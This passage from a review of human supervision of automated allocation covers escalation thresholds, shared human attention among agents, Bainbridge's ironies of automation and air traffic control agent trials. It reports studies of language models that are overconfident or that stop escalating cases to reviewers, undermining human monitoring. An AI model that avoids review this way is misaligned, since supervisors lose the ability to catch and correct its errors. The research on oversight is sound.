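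Escalation by uncertainty sends the supervisor the allocations that the system rates as doubtful. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a system should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. This rule assumes that the supervisor is always right. With a review cost of 0.05 and an error cost of 10, it escalates any allocation with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but our fallible supervisor improves outcomes only when that chance is above 2.5%.

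The rule also needs a good estimate of the chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and found them overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. One small model learned to apply the rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it invented estimates, so it made the right choice only about 84% of the time.

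Other tests of AI systems found the same weakness:

- In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), 62% of the predictions about tasks that agents had failed put the chance of success at 70% or more.
- *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tuned a policy that used only the models' stated confidence, and it changed none of the decisions of the five models.
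- An escalation rule in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) sent people 2 of 60 cases. Both were real errors, but so were 19 of the 58 cases it left alone.

A better signal of which cases need review helps somewhat. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the 20% of cases that people would review. Raw model confidence left 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed, and a separate estimate of whether the model could answer correctly left 29.1%. The quality of the signal can matter more than the model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability.

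An optimiser may give no warning of an error. When C's airline overstated its costs, nothing in the calculation looked doubtful, because the error was in the input.

A system that escalates too few cases can also fail to learn that it is wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns its own reliability from expert reviews and gets no feedback on answers it accepts without review. If its first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop sending such cases to the expert and never discover that many of its answers are wrong. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of reliability until it has enough reviews. It is also less likely to send a case for review when the experts have a backlog, because each extra case delays later ones.

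Escalation by stakes puts the decisions where an error could cost the most at the top of the supervisor's list. This helps with the rare losses of 1,000, provided the system can recognise them in advance. But an airline that overstates its costs would get more of the supervisor's attention as well as better slots. Small errors can also add up unnoticed. If an allocator wrongly costs one drone operator 5 euros on each of 1,000 flights, the operator loses 5,000 euros, but no single flight would reach a 100-euro threshold for review. Checking each operator's monthly total would reveal the pattern.

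These weaknesses are a reason to combine the methods. A supervisor with time for 90 reviews might spend 70 on escalated allocations and 20 on a random sample of the rest to see what the escalation rule misses.

### Human attention as a shared resource

When several automated systems need the same person, that person's time also becomes a scarce shared resource. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem with several AI agents, each of which has a task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working in the meantime. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A central controller tries to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions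 and answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has more other work, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one of their examples, adding a unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time.

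They also prove that no method that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being answered from the records. Task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.100 rather than 6.135. Then task C arrives, which is even less urgent but can only be answered by the person. The person should now answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650, because A's answer will probably be found in the records, leaving the person free to answer C.

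Calculating the best policy exactly becomes impractical with many tasks. Wang and colleagues instead calculate a "pairwise price of shared attention", which is the extra cost two tasks incur by sharing one person rather than each having their own. If both tasks can only wait for an answer, the price is the lower of their delay costs per period multiplied by the expected wait for the person. For tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1, and a person who is available half the time, the expected wait is two periods and the price is 1 × 2 = 2. The price resembles a VCG payment, but the controller uses it only for planning and nobody pays it.

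In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible policy. It cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. A version that ignored the queue for the person did nearly as well in these small sets, but its disadvantage grew to about 12% with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, pricing attention saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring the queue, close to the 9.4% predicted by the theoretical model. However, there were only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. Pricing attention saved nothing when searches were expensive but the person was always available.

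The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for the demand on the person's attention but not the harm from mistaken overrides. It also assumes that the controller has accurate information about how urgent each task is. If the agents belonged to rival companies, each company would have a reason to exaggerate the urgency of its tasks, just as C's airline has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

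### Bainbridge's argument

So far, *d* has depended on the supervisor and the time available. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself can reduce *d*. Her argument, which is mainly about industrial plants, starts with designers, who automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

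Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires knowing the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way, and usually faces abnormal conditions that require extra skill.

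Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also has to check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it decides better than the operator does. If the computer considers more factors, and faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training.

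The last step of the argument applies only partly to allocation, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A controller can see that a sequence of arrivals exceeds a sector's capacity, or leaves one flight waiting for three hours, without recalculating the sequence. But they probably can't see that another sequence would cost 5% less.

Gan and Gan modelled how a better automated checker affects human skill. When the checker improves, each unit of skill prevents fewer errors, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs pays for less practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. An organisation with a strong checker caught 99.3% while it worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. Both wrongly flagged 5% of correct items, the same rate as our supervisor. If 2%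 of allocations are wrong, catching 75.0% of them gives a gain of 0.052 per decision, while catching 21.5% gives a loss of 0.055.

These results come from a model that assumes skills decay. Gan and Gan also cite a study in which doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance, though the study could not rule out other causes.

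Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. US nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, according to Gan and Gan. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work. She also held that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. For slots, that could mean keeping first come, first served and accepting the 400 euros it cost in the three-flight example.

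*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to her own field and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

The formula treats *d* as a single number, but correcting an error takes several steps, such as noticing it and fixing it in time. If a supervisor notices 75% of wrong allocations and fixes 80% of those in time, *d* is 0.6. If a shorter veto window lets them fix only 40% of the errors they notice, *d* is 0.3. The four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* help identify where correction fails, and each applies differently to approval, veto and rule-setting.

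**Causal power** means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the outcome. The framework excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but counts unattractive options as real. A controller who can only approve each slot or let it go to waste therefore has some power, though less than one who can substitute another flight. A veto gives the supervisor no power over an allocation that takes effect before they can respond. Rule-setters have power over future allocations but usually not over the flight waiting now. Lack of choice may also affect how supervisors see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash.

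**Epistemic access** includes knowing which action would reduce a risk. Under approval, the supervisor sees every proposal, but the proposal can influence their judgement. One remedy is for them to form their own view before seeing it. If that added 40 seconds to each check, they could check only 45 allocations an hour. Under veto, they also have to know which of the allocations they can still stop deserve attention. A rule-setter needs figures for each airline or user, because total delay is the same whether B or C waits.

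**Self-control** includes the ability to stay attentive and to carry out a decision. Boredom is especially harmful under veto, because allocations keep taking effect while the supervisor's mind wanders. Approval forces the supervisor to act, but a tired person can click "accept" 90 times an hour without thinking. Supervisors who set rules can choose when to study the results, so they depend less on constant attention.

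**Fitting intentions** means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risks and gives suitable weight to everyone's interests. Other duties can conflict with these aims. A controller whose manager measures throughput has a reason to approve quickly, and one who must file a report after every veto has a reason to avoid vetoes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm the career of someone judged on throughput. A rule-setter whose bonus depends on total delay may neglect how the delay is shared.

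Paying supervisors for accuracy becomes less effective as the system improves. When errors are rare, someone who accepts everything is nearly always right and earns almost as much as someone who checks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to keep a person checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the system's error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that minimum.

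Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the system fails. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors need different safeguards under each form of supervision. Under approval, the software can discard a planted allocation after the supervisor accepts it. Under veto, the software has to cancel the planted allocation if the supervisor does nothing. A rule-setter could receive a test report in which one airline's delays are suspiciously high, as long as nobody changes the live rules in response.

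## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation

Experiments can measure how often supervisors correct wrong allocations and how often they make right ones worse. They can also compare ways of dividing the work between people and machines. The early studies, from 1995 to 2014, tested older kinds of automation, so they are better evidence about human attention than about how well people supervise current AI.

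### Taking over after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. Participants had different levels of control over the decisions, and then the expert system failed. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people follow decisions instead of working them out.

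The out-of-the-loop problem is the slower or poorer takeover by people who have been passively monitoring a system. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, it combines a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening and likely to happen next) with a loss of manual skill. A flow manager can lose track within minutes of which flights hold which slots, but skill at building a sequence by hand probably takes weeks or months to fade. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can therefore measure the loss of awareness but not the loss of skill.

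Researchers hoped that a medium level of automation would keep people involved while providing most of automation's benefits. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested this idea with thirty people, who controlled a changing process at various levels of automation and had to recover from failures. The results were complicated and did not show that any single level was best.

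Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over later functions in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one ranking follows another. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), though not significantly.

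The harm was most likely when automation went from helping to analyse information to helping to select an action. An allocator takes this step when it goes from forecasting that a sector will be overloaded to proposing which flights should wait. Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't avoid this step, because the supervisor is reviewing an action the software has already selected.

Kendall's tau shows how consistent an effect is but not how large, so an air traffic organisation can't use these figures to estimate how much slower its controllers would be after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

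### Missing what the software misses

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers intervene only if two aircraft come too close. A decision aid warned of such conflicts. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers who worked without it.

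The controllers could evidently find that conflict, since they did better without help. Their result is an example of automation bias, in which people trust software without checking it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a flow manager overlooks an overloaded sector that the allocator ignored. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a flow manager accepts a reroute into a sector that the map shows is closed. The review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams.

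A single conflict is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Onnasch and colleagues included the controller study in their meta-analysis and recorded no relationship between the degree of automation and any of their six outcomes. The comparison with unaided controllers is still useful because it separates automation bias from sensible reliance. Someone who accepts 100 recommendations, one of them wrong, is biased if they would have caught the error without the software, but may otherwise be relying on it sensibly.

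### When a team does worse than the AI alone

A person and an AI working together can outperform the person and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI picks the better of two allocations 90% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 18% of cases only the AI is right, and in 8% only the person is, so they disagree in 26% of cases. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the team is right 85% of the time. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 69% of its disagreements correctly.

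*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found that human-AI teams often do no better than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Gaube and colleagues, citing Rieger and colleagues (2025), write that supervision disappoints because people fail to detect wrong outputs or to intervene effectively, and because they introduce errors and biases of their own.

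*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved could still help a supervisor who has more decisions than they can check, though the added confidence could do harm if it leads them to stop looking sooner.

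*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted errors in three X-ray experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed, so the true shares may be lower. The person helped most with problems that required scientific judgement or looking at the plotted results, but almost always left the repair to the agents. The person also made mistakes, mostly slips and misread statuses. In the third experiment, the person said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent checked the files on disk and corrected this. The paper did not compare these teams with unsupervised agents, so it can't show whether the person improved the results overall.

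### Three ways to supervise an inventory optimiser

The experiment by Baek and colleagues did include that comparison. The task was to order stock for one product over a series of periods. Each unit sold earned a fixed profit, and each unit left over cost money to store. Orders could arrive late or, in some games, never. An optimiser estimated demand from past sales, set a target stock level, and ordered the difference between that target and the stock on hand or on its way, up to a cap.

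Sixty-nine participants in a classroom each played up to three games based on real sales data from the clothing company H&M. In one game, they saw the optimiser's recommendation and placed the order themselves. In another, a language model adjusted the recommendation and explained its reasoning before the participant placed the order. In the remaining game, the language model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers randomly assigned the three arrangements to the games and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants completed 187 of a possible 207 games, as some ran out of time or stopped for other reasons.

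The score is the profit divided by what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over, which is usually impossible.

| Arrangement | Who places the order | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | Optimiser | 0.376 |
| Optimiser and person | Person | 0.466 |
| Optimiser and language model | Language model | 0.482 |
| Optimiser and language model, with human guidance | Language model | 0.464 |
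| Optimiser, language model and person | Person | 0.534 |

People improved on both the optimiser alone and the optimiser combined with the language model, and both differences were statistically significant. People who had both the optimiser and the language model also scored about 10% higher than the better of two benchmarks, the language model without a person and the person without a language model. This team therefore succeeded by the standard of Vaccaro and colleagues. However, the "person alone" already had the optimiser's recommendation, and nobody played without any help.

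The two arrangements where the person placed the order resemble approval in supervised allocation, written guidance is closest to rule-setting, and none of the arrangements resembles a veto. Guidance scored 0.072 lower than letting the person decide, after adjusting for differences between players and games. It also scored slightly lower than the language model without guidance, though Baek and colleagues do not report a test of that difference.

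The experiment can't show why guidance did worse, because the person both lost the final decision and took part only every fourth period. A person who placed every fourth order, or gave guidance in every period, might have scored in between. Baek and colleagues say that a stronger model, or a better way of turning people's intentions into actions, could narrow or reverse the gap.

The experiment was also limited to three games. The statistical tests show that other players would probably get similar results with the same products and sequence of demand, but not that people would add as much value in other inventory problems. Ordering stock for one product also involves no competing claims, so the experiment doesn't test whether supervisors would divide a scarce resource fairly or recognise when an airline exaggerates its costs.

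### Where the people added value

The clearest human contribution came in the game where some orders never arrived. The optimiser kept counting a lost order as stock on its way. If the target is 300 units, with 100 on hand and 150 in a lost order, the optimiser orders 50, while someone who realises that the 150 will never come orders 200. The language model could work this out but didn't always do so. When it didn't, participants ordered more than it recommended. In a game where the product was a blazer, participants ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. They also tended to depart from its advice just after demand jumped.

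Baek and colleagues also tested the software without people on a larger set of 1,320 inventory problems, and the results suggest when another check on the optimiser is worthwhile. The optimiser averaged 0.445 alone and 0.538 when combined with the language model Gemini 3 Flash. When orders could get lost, it scored 0.154 alone and 0.385 with the language model. But when past demand was a good guide to future demand, the optimiser did better alone (0.802 against 0.771), because the language model sometimes treated random variation as a pattern.

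The language model also weakened the effect of the objective that people had set. When lost sales cost more relative to storage, an allocator should keep more stock. The researchers changed the costs so that the ideal chance of having enough stock rose from 50% to 95%. The share of periods with stock left over rose by 12.7 percentage points under the optimiser, 6.9 points when the language model adjusted the optimiser's orders and 2.8 points when the language model worked alone. Changing the costs may therefore affect allocation much less than a rule-setter intends.

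Working with a language model could raise the average score without anyone beating both their own score and the model's, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. To rule this out, Baek and colleagues derived a minimum for the share of people who did beat both. For example, if 70% of people would score 0.5 or less whether they worked alone or copied the model, but 60% score above 0.5 when they work with it, then at least 30% must belong to both groups and benefit from the collaboration.

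For the three games, the estimated minimums were 60%, 30% and 36%. These are probably too high, because the method uses the largest gap between two groups of scores, and some gap appears by chance even if the groups don't really differ. With about 20 players in each group, this chance gap averages about 17 percentage points. The first game's result is well above this, but the other two are less convincing. In the second game, the average individual effect was slightly negative (−0.012), so any players' gains were offset by others who did worse than they or the model would have done alone.

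### Dividing flights between a controller and a machine

An organisation can split the work between a person and a machine instead of having the person check every decision. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which manages high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, plans to automate simple flights and leave complex ones to controllers. This should keep the controllers active and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem. In an earlier experiment by de Rooij and colleagues, controllers preferred to delegate conflict-free flights on direct routes.

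For the thesis *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* at Delft University of Technology, Verkade built software that assigns each flight to either the controller or the automation. One minute before a flight enters the sector, the software counts the other flights that this flight may come close to. The first version assigns the flight to the controller if the count is at least five and to the automation otherwise. The second version also tries to limit "mixed" conflicts, in which one aircraft belongs to the controller and the other to the automation. Controllers can reassign any flight at any time.

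Two professional controllers from Maastricht tried both versions in a simulator, in opposite orders, with the same 25 minutes of busy traffic each time. One run crashed after 21 minutes. They reassigned about half of all flights:

| | Complexity only | Fewer mixed conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| First controller | 36 of 70 (51%) | 19 of 64 (30%) |
| Second controller | 47 of 70 (67%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |

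Both controllers liked to solve the difficult part of a flight and then pass the flight to the automation, so some of these changes had nothing to do with a bad allocation. But they made many changes within two minutes of the allocation, which suggests that they disagreed with it. Both said that they strongly distrusted the allocator and the automation.

The automation could resolve conflicts only by changing an aircraft's altitude, and the allocator didn't check whether an altitude change would be enough. The automation also didn't alert the controller when it couldn't resolve a conflict. The controllers therefore had to watch the automated flights as well as their own, even though dividing the flights was meant to spare them that monitoring. In an earlier test on static traffic pictures, the method for identifying relevant flights was about 90% accurate, but both controllers found its selections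 questionable in moving traffic, and one stopped using its display after a few minutes.

A design oversight made matters worse by letting the allocator give a flight to the automation at the one-minute mark even if a controller had already taken charge of it. The first controller lost 15 flights this way. One had already been instructed to descend when the automation turned it towards its exit point and into the path of a climbing aircraft. The two came within one nautical mile of each other at the same altitude, although the required separation was five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. They remained too close for almost a minute, and neither the controller nor the automation intervened. The briefing had made the controller responsible for mixed conflicts, but Verkade suggests the controller may have been waiting to see what the automation would do.

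The second version didn't reduce mixed conflicts. It also guaranteed each side a minimum share of the flights, so when controllers handed over flights they had finished with, it sent the controllers new ones regardless of complexity. Because the experiment had only two participants, Verkade treats all the results as exploratory. It had no condition in which controllers handled all the traffic or approved each automated instruction, so it can't show whether dividing the flights works better than either.

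### Active tasks, workload, timing and practice

Keeping people active has the most direct experimental support. Besides Endsley and Kiris's results, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) found that people responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept part of the control task than when the machine did all of it. It also warns that automating a task at every opportunity can reduce people's overall ability to respond. The Delft results add the practical condition that the person must be able to leave the machine's share alone. Otherwise they have an active task and a monitoring task at the same time.

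That combination is risky, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Giving a supervisor fewer other duties should therefore help. Automating more of the same task is a less promising way to reduce their workload, since Onnasch and colleagues found that it tends to reduce awareness too.

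The evidence on timing is weaker. Both Delft controllers thought one minute before entry was too late to allocate a flight. But Verkade didn't test an earlier moment, and an earlier allocation might be out of date by the time the flight arrived. In the inventory experiment, the effect of acting more often can't be separated from the effect of having the final say.

The 2010 review found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Rehearsing failures might work better, as Bainbridge's proposal for regular manual control implies. None of these experiments compared supervisors who had rehearsed failures with those who had not, so they neither support nor refute that proposal.

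Using students and short sessions can distort the results in either direction. Students may catch fewer errors than professionals because they lack the knowledge that helps a controller recognise an implausible sequence. In a short session, failures have to be far more common than they are in service, and participants who expect a failure are more likely to notice it. The detection rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a working supervisor would catch. Differences between arrangements are a safer guide, though they too can change as people learn. Both Delft controllers reported a lower workload in their second run, although they had used the two versions in opposite orders, so 25 minutes of experience may have mattered more than which version they used.

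## Simulator trials with professional operators

Professional operators can judge whether an AI allocator meets their profession's standards and whether they could follow its decisions fast enough to step in. Most trials in which they do so come from air traffic control. Several are part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the company that controls most UK airspace), the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

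Controllers allocate airspace one clearance at a time. Each clearance assigns an aircraft a heading or flight level, and every other aircraft must then keep clear of it. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) explains that one controller normally handles the traffic in each UK sector, so hiring more controllers could mean redesigning the airspace. Software that proposes or issues clearances might let one person handle more aircraft instead.

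### A controller's exam for software

Trainees at NATS spend five months on a basic course, with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) turned this course into a test for software agents in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Developers can run the training exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from trainees.

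The researchers tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews, discussions with instructors and training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and flight levels. It adjusts these with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variations on a plan and moves towards the better ones.

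Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor rated four competencies in each run, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports as a set and graded each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed error limit, and the assessor may excuse a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them. An agent passes only if all four competencies are satisfactory.

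The table shows whether the assessor found each competency satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither agent passed. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control missed the levels at which they should have entered the next sector, one by a wide margin. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term. Its developers then changed the rules so that Hawk identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left the sector at its agreed level.

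Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its developers required every plan to meet the exit conditions. It did worse than Hawk on controlling technique. Instructors look for orderly, repeatable methods, but Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths.

Computing power was also a problem. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by an air navigation trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS says that one agent could not plan in real time until the team limited how far ahead it looked. The agent then responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning, and failed. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power rather than the agent's logic. If he is right, the January grades partly reflect how fast the code ran.

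### How far the instructors agreed

Exam grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers randomly shuffled each instructor's scores. The instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees.

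These figures show that instructors largely agreed on which runs were better, but not closely enough to make a single borderline grade reliable. Hawk's improvement is more convincing than any one grade, because three competencies improved together and the written comments describe specific changes in its behaviour. But the paper describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk presumably took the same three in August as in January. By August, its developers had read detailed reports of its mistakes in those exercises, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

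### Why Hawk still failed on safety

According to the assessor, Hawk maintained the required separation between aircraft throughout, but it issued one unsafe clearance, which it corrected with new headings, and failed six times to *ensure* separation. The assessor commented similarly on Falcon, which had no losses of separation but did not ensure safety in several situations.

The course teaches controllers to issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the controllers could give no further instructions. Suppose two aircraft at 30,000 feet will cross paths in six minutes, and the controller plans to turn one of them in four. A turn on time would keep them far enough apart, but if the radio fails or the pilot misses the call, they may collide. A controller trained at NATS would move one aircraft to a different level now and return it to 30,000 feet once the two have passed.

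Both agents would have received a perfect score if the exam had counted only losses of separation. If one unprotected clearance in 1,000 led to a loss of separation because the follow-up instruction didn't arrive, an agent that issued six of them in 90 minutes would cause a loss about once every 250 hours. A 90-minute exam would have only a 0.6% chance of including one. The instructors could recognise the unsafe technique in each clearance, so they didn't have to wait for a rare failure.

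Anyone supervising Hawk would face the same difficulty. Waiting until two aircraft come too close may leave little time to act, but checking whether every clearance is fail-safe requires doing much of the controller's thinking.

### What the grades leave out

Hawk is a set of hand-written rules and Falcon is a conventional optimiser, so their grades don't show how well frontier AI models would do in the same exam. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the Bluebird partners have developed five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but the January and August rounds tested only the rule-based and optimising ones.

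The exam also covers only part of the job. Carvell and colleagues excluded communication and human factors, two of the six competencies on which trainees are graded. The agents sent clearances directly to the simulator rather than speaking to pilots, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. None of the four remaining competencies concerns how delay is shared between airlines, so an agent could pass and still give one airline most of the detours.

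Bluebird's digital twin, a detailed software model of the airspace and its traffic, closely matched the college's simulator. It reproduced aircraft positions from trainees' exams with an average horizontal error of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within limits that instructors had suggested, and staff checked the others by hand. These results show only that the twin matches a training simulator. Unusual events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions still needed manual set-up.

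A later Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses the weakness on which Hawk failed. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, explain that rule-based agents usually assume a standard manoeuvre will work in a familiar situation, when it may create a new conflict further on. Mallard also uses rules, but simulates their consequences before it issues a clearance. Its cycle has four steps:

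1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring the others.
2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and pilot delays, and tests what would happen if aircraft received no instructions for 15 minutes.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a remedy from a ranked list that experts helped to write, then simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy causes another conflict, it deals with that one or goes back and tries something else.
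4. Once it has a safe plan for every aircraft, it issues clearances as the conditions for each are met.

The 15-minute test closely resembles the fail-safe standard that the assessor applied to Hawk. But Kent and colleagues report only initial tests in simplified scenarios and preliminary walkthroughs with controllers, and the full exam had not yet taken place.

Mallard also needs a simpler kind of airspace, in which aircraft stay on predefined routes with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. With three tracks and 20 flight levels for each aircraft, there are 60 combinations for one aircraft and 3,600 for two. If a controller could choose among 72 headings (one every five degrees) and the same 20 levels, there would be 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and more than 2 million for two. Restricting the routes makes the search faster and its results easier to follow, but it rules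 out some direct routes.

NATS also planned to test an agent on live traffic in 2026, according to the journalists Karp and Iannotta. The agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. This "shadow" arrangement uses real demand and puts nobody at risk. But once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, the simulated and real aircraft follow different paths, and the outcome of the agent's plan depends only on the simulator. A shadow trial also can't show how well controllers would supervise the agent, because they are busy controlling the real traffic without it.

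In an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled a sector over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the controllers' comments afterwards on the agent's work helped developers correct unrealistic features of the simulator.

### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

A competent agent still needs a supervisor who can tell when it is wrong. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon control a simulated sector. The display listed recent clearances and, when a controller selected an aircraft, marked the others that limited where it could safely and efficiently go. For Falcon, the display also drew each aircraft's planned route. Hawk plans only its next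 clearance, so controllers had to infer what it would do from what it had already done.

Marking the relevant aircraft let controllers find faults in the agents' reasoning. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers noticed that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and judged Hawk overcautious. At that speed, the faster aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, and one of the two may have left the sector by then.

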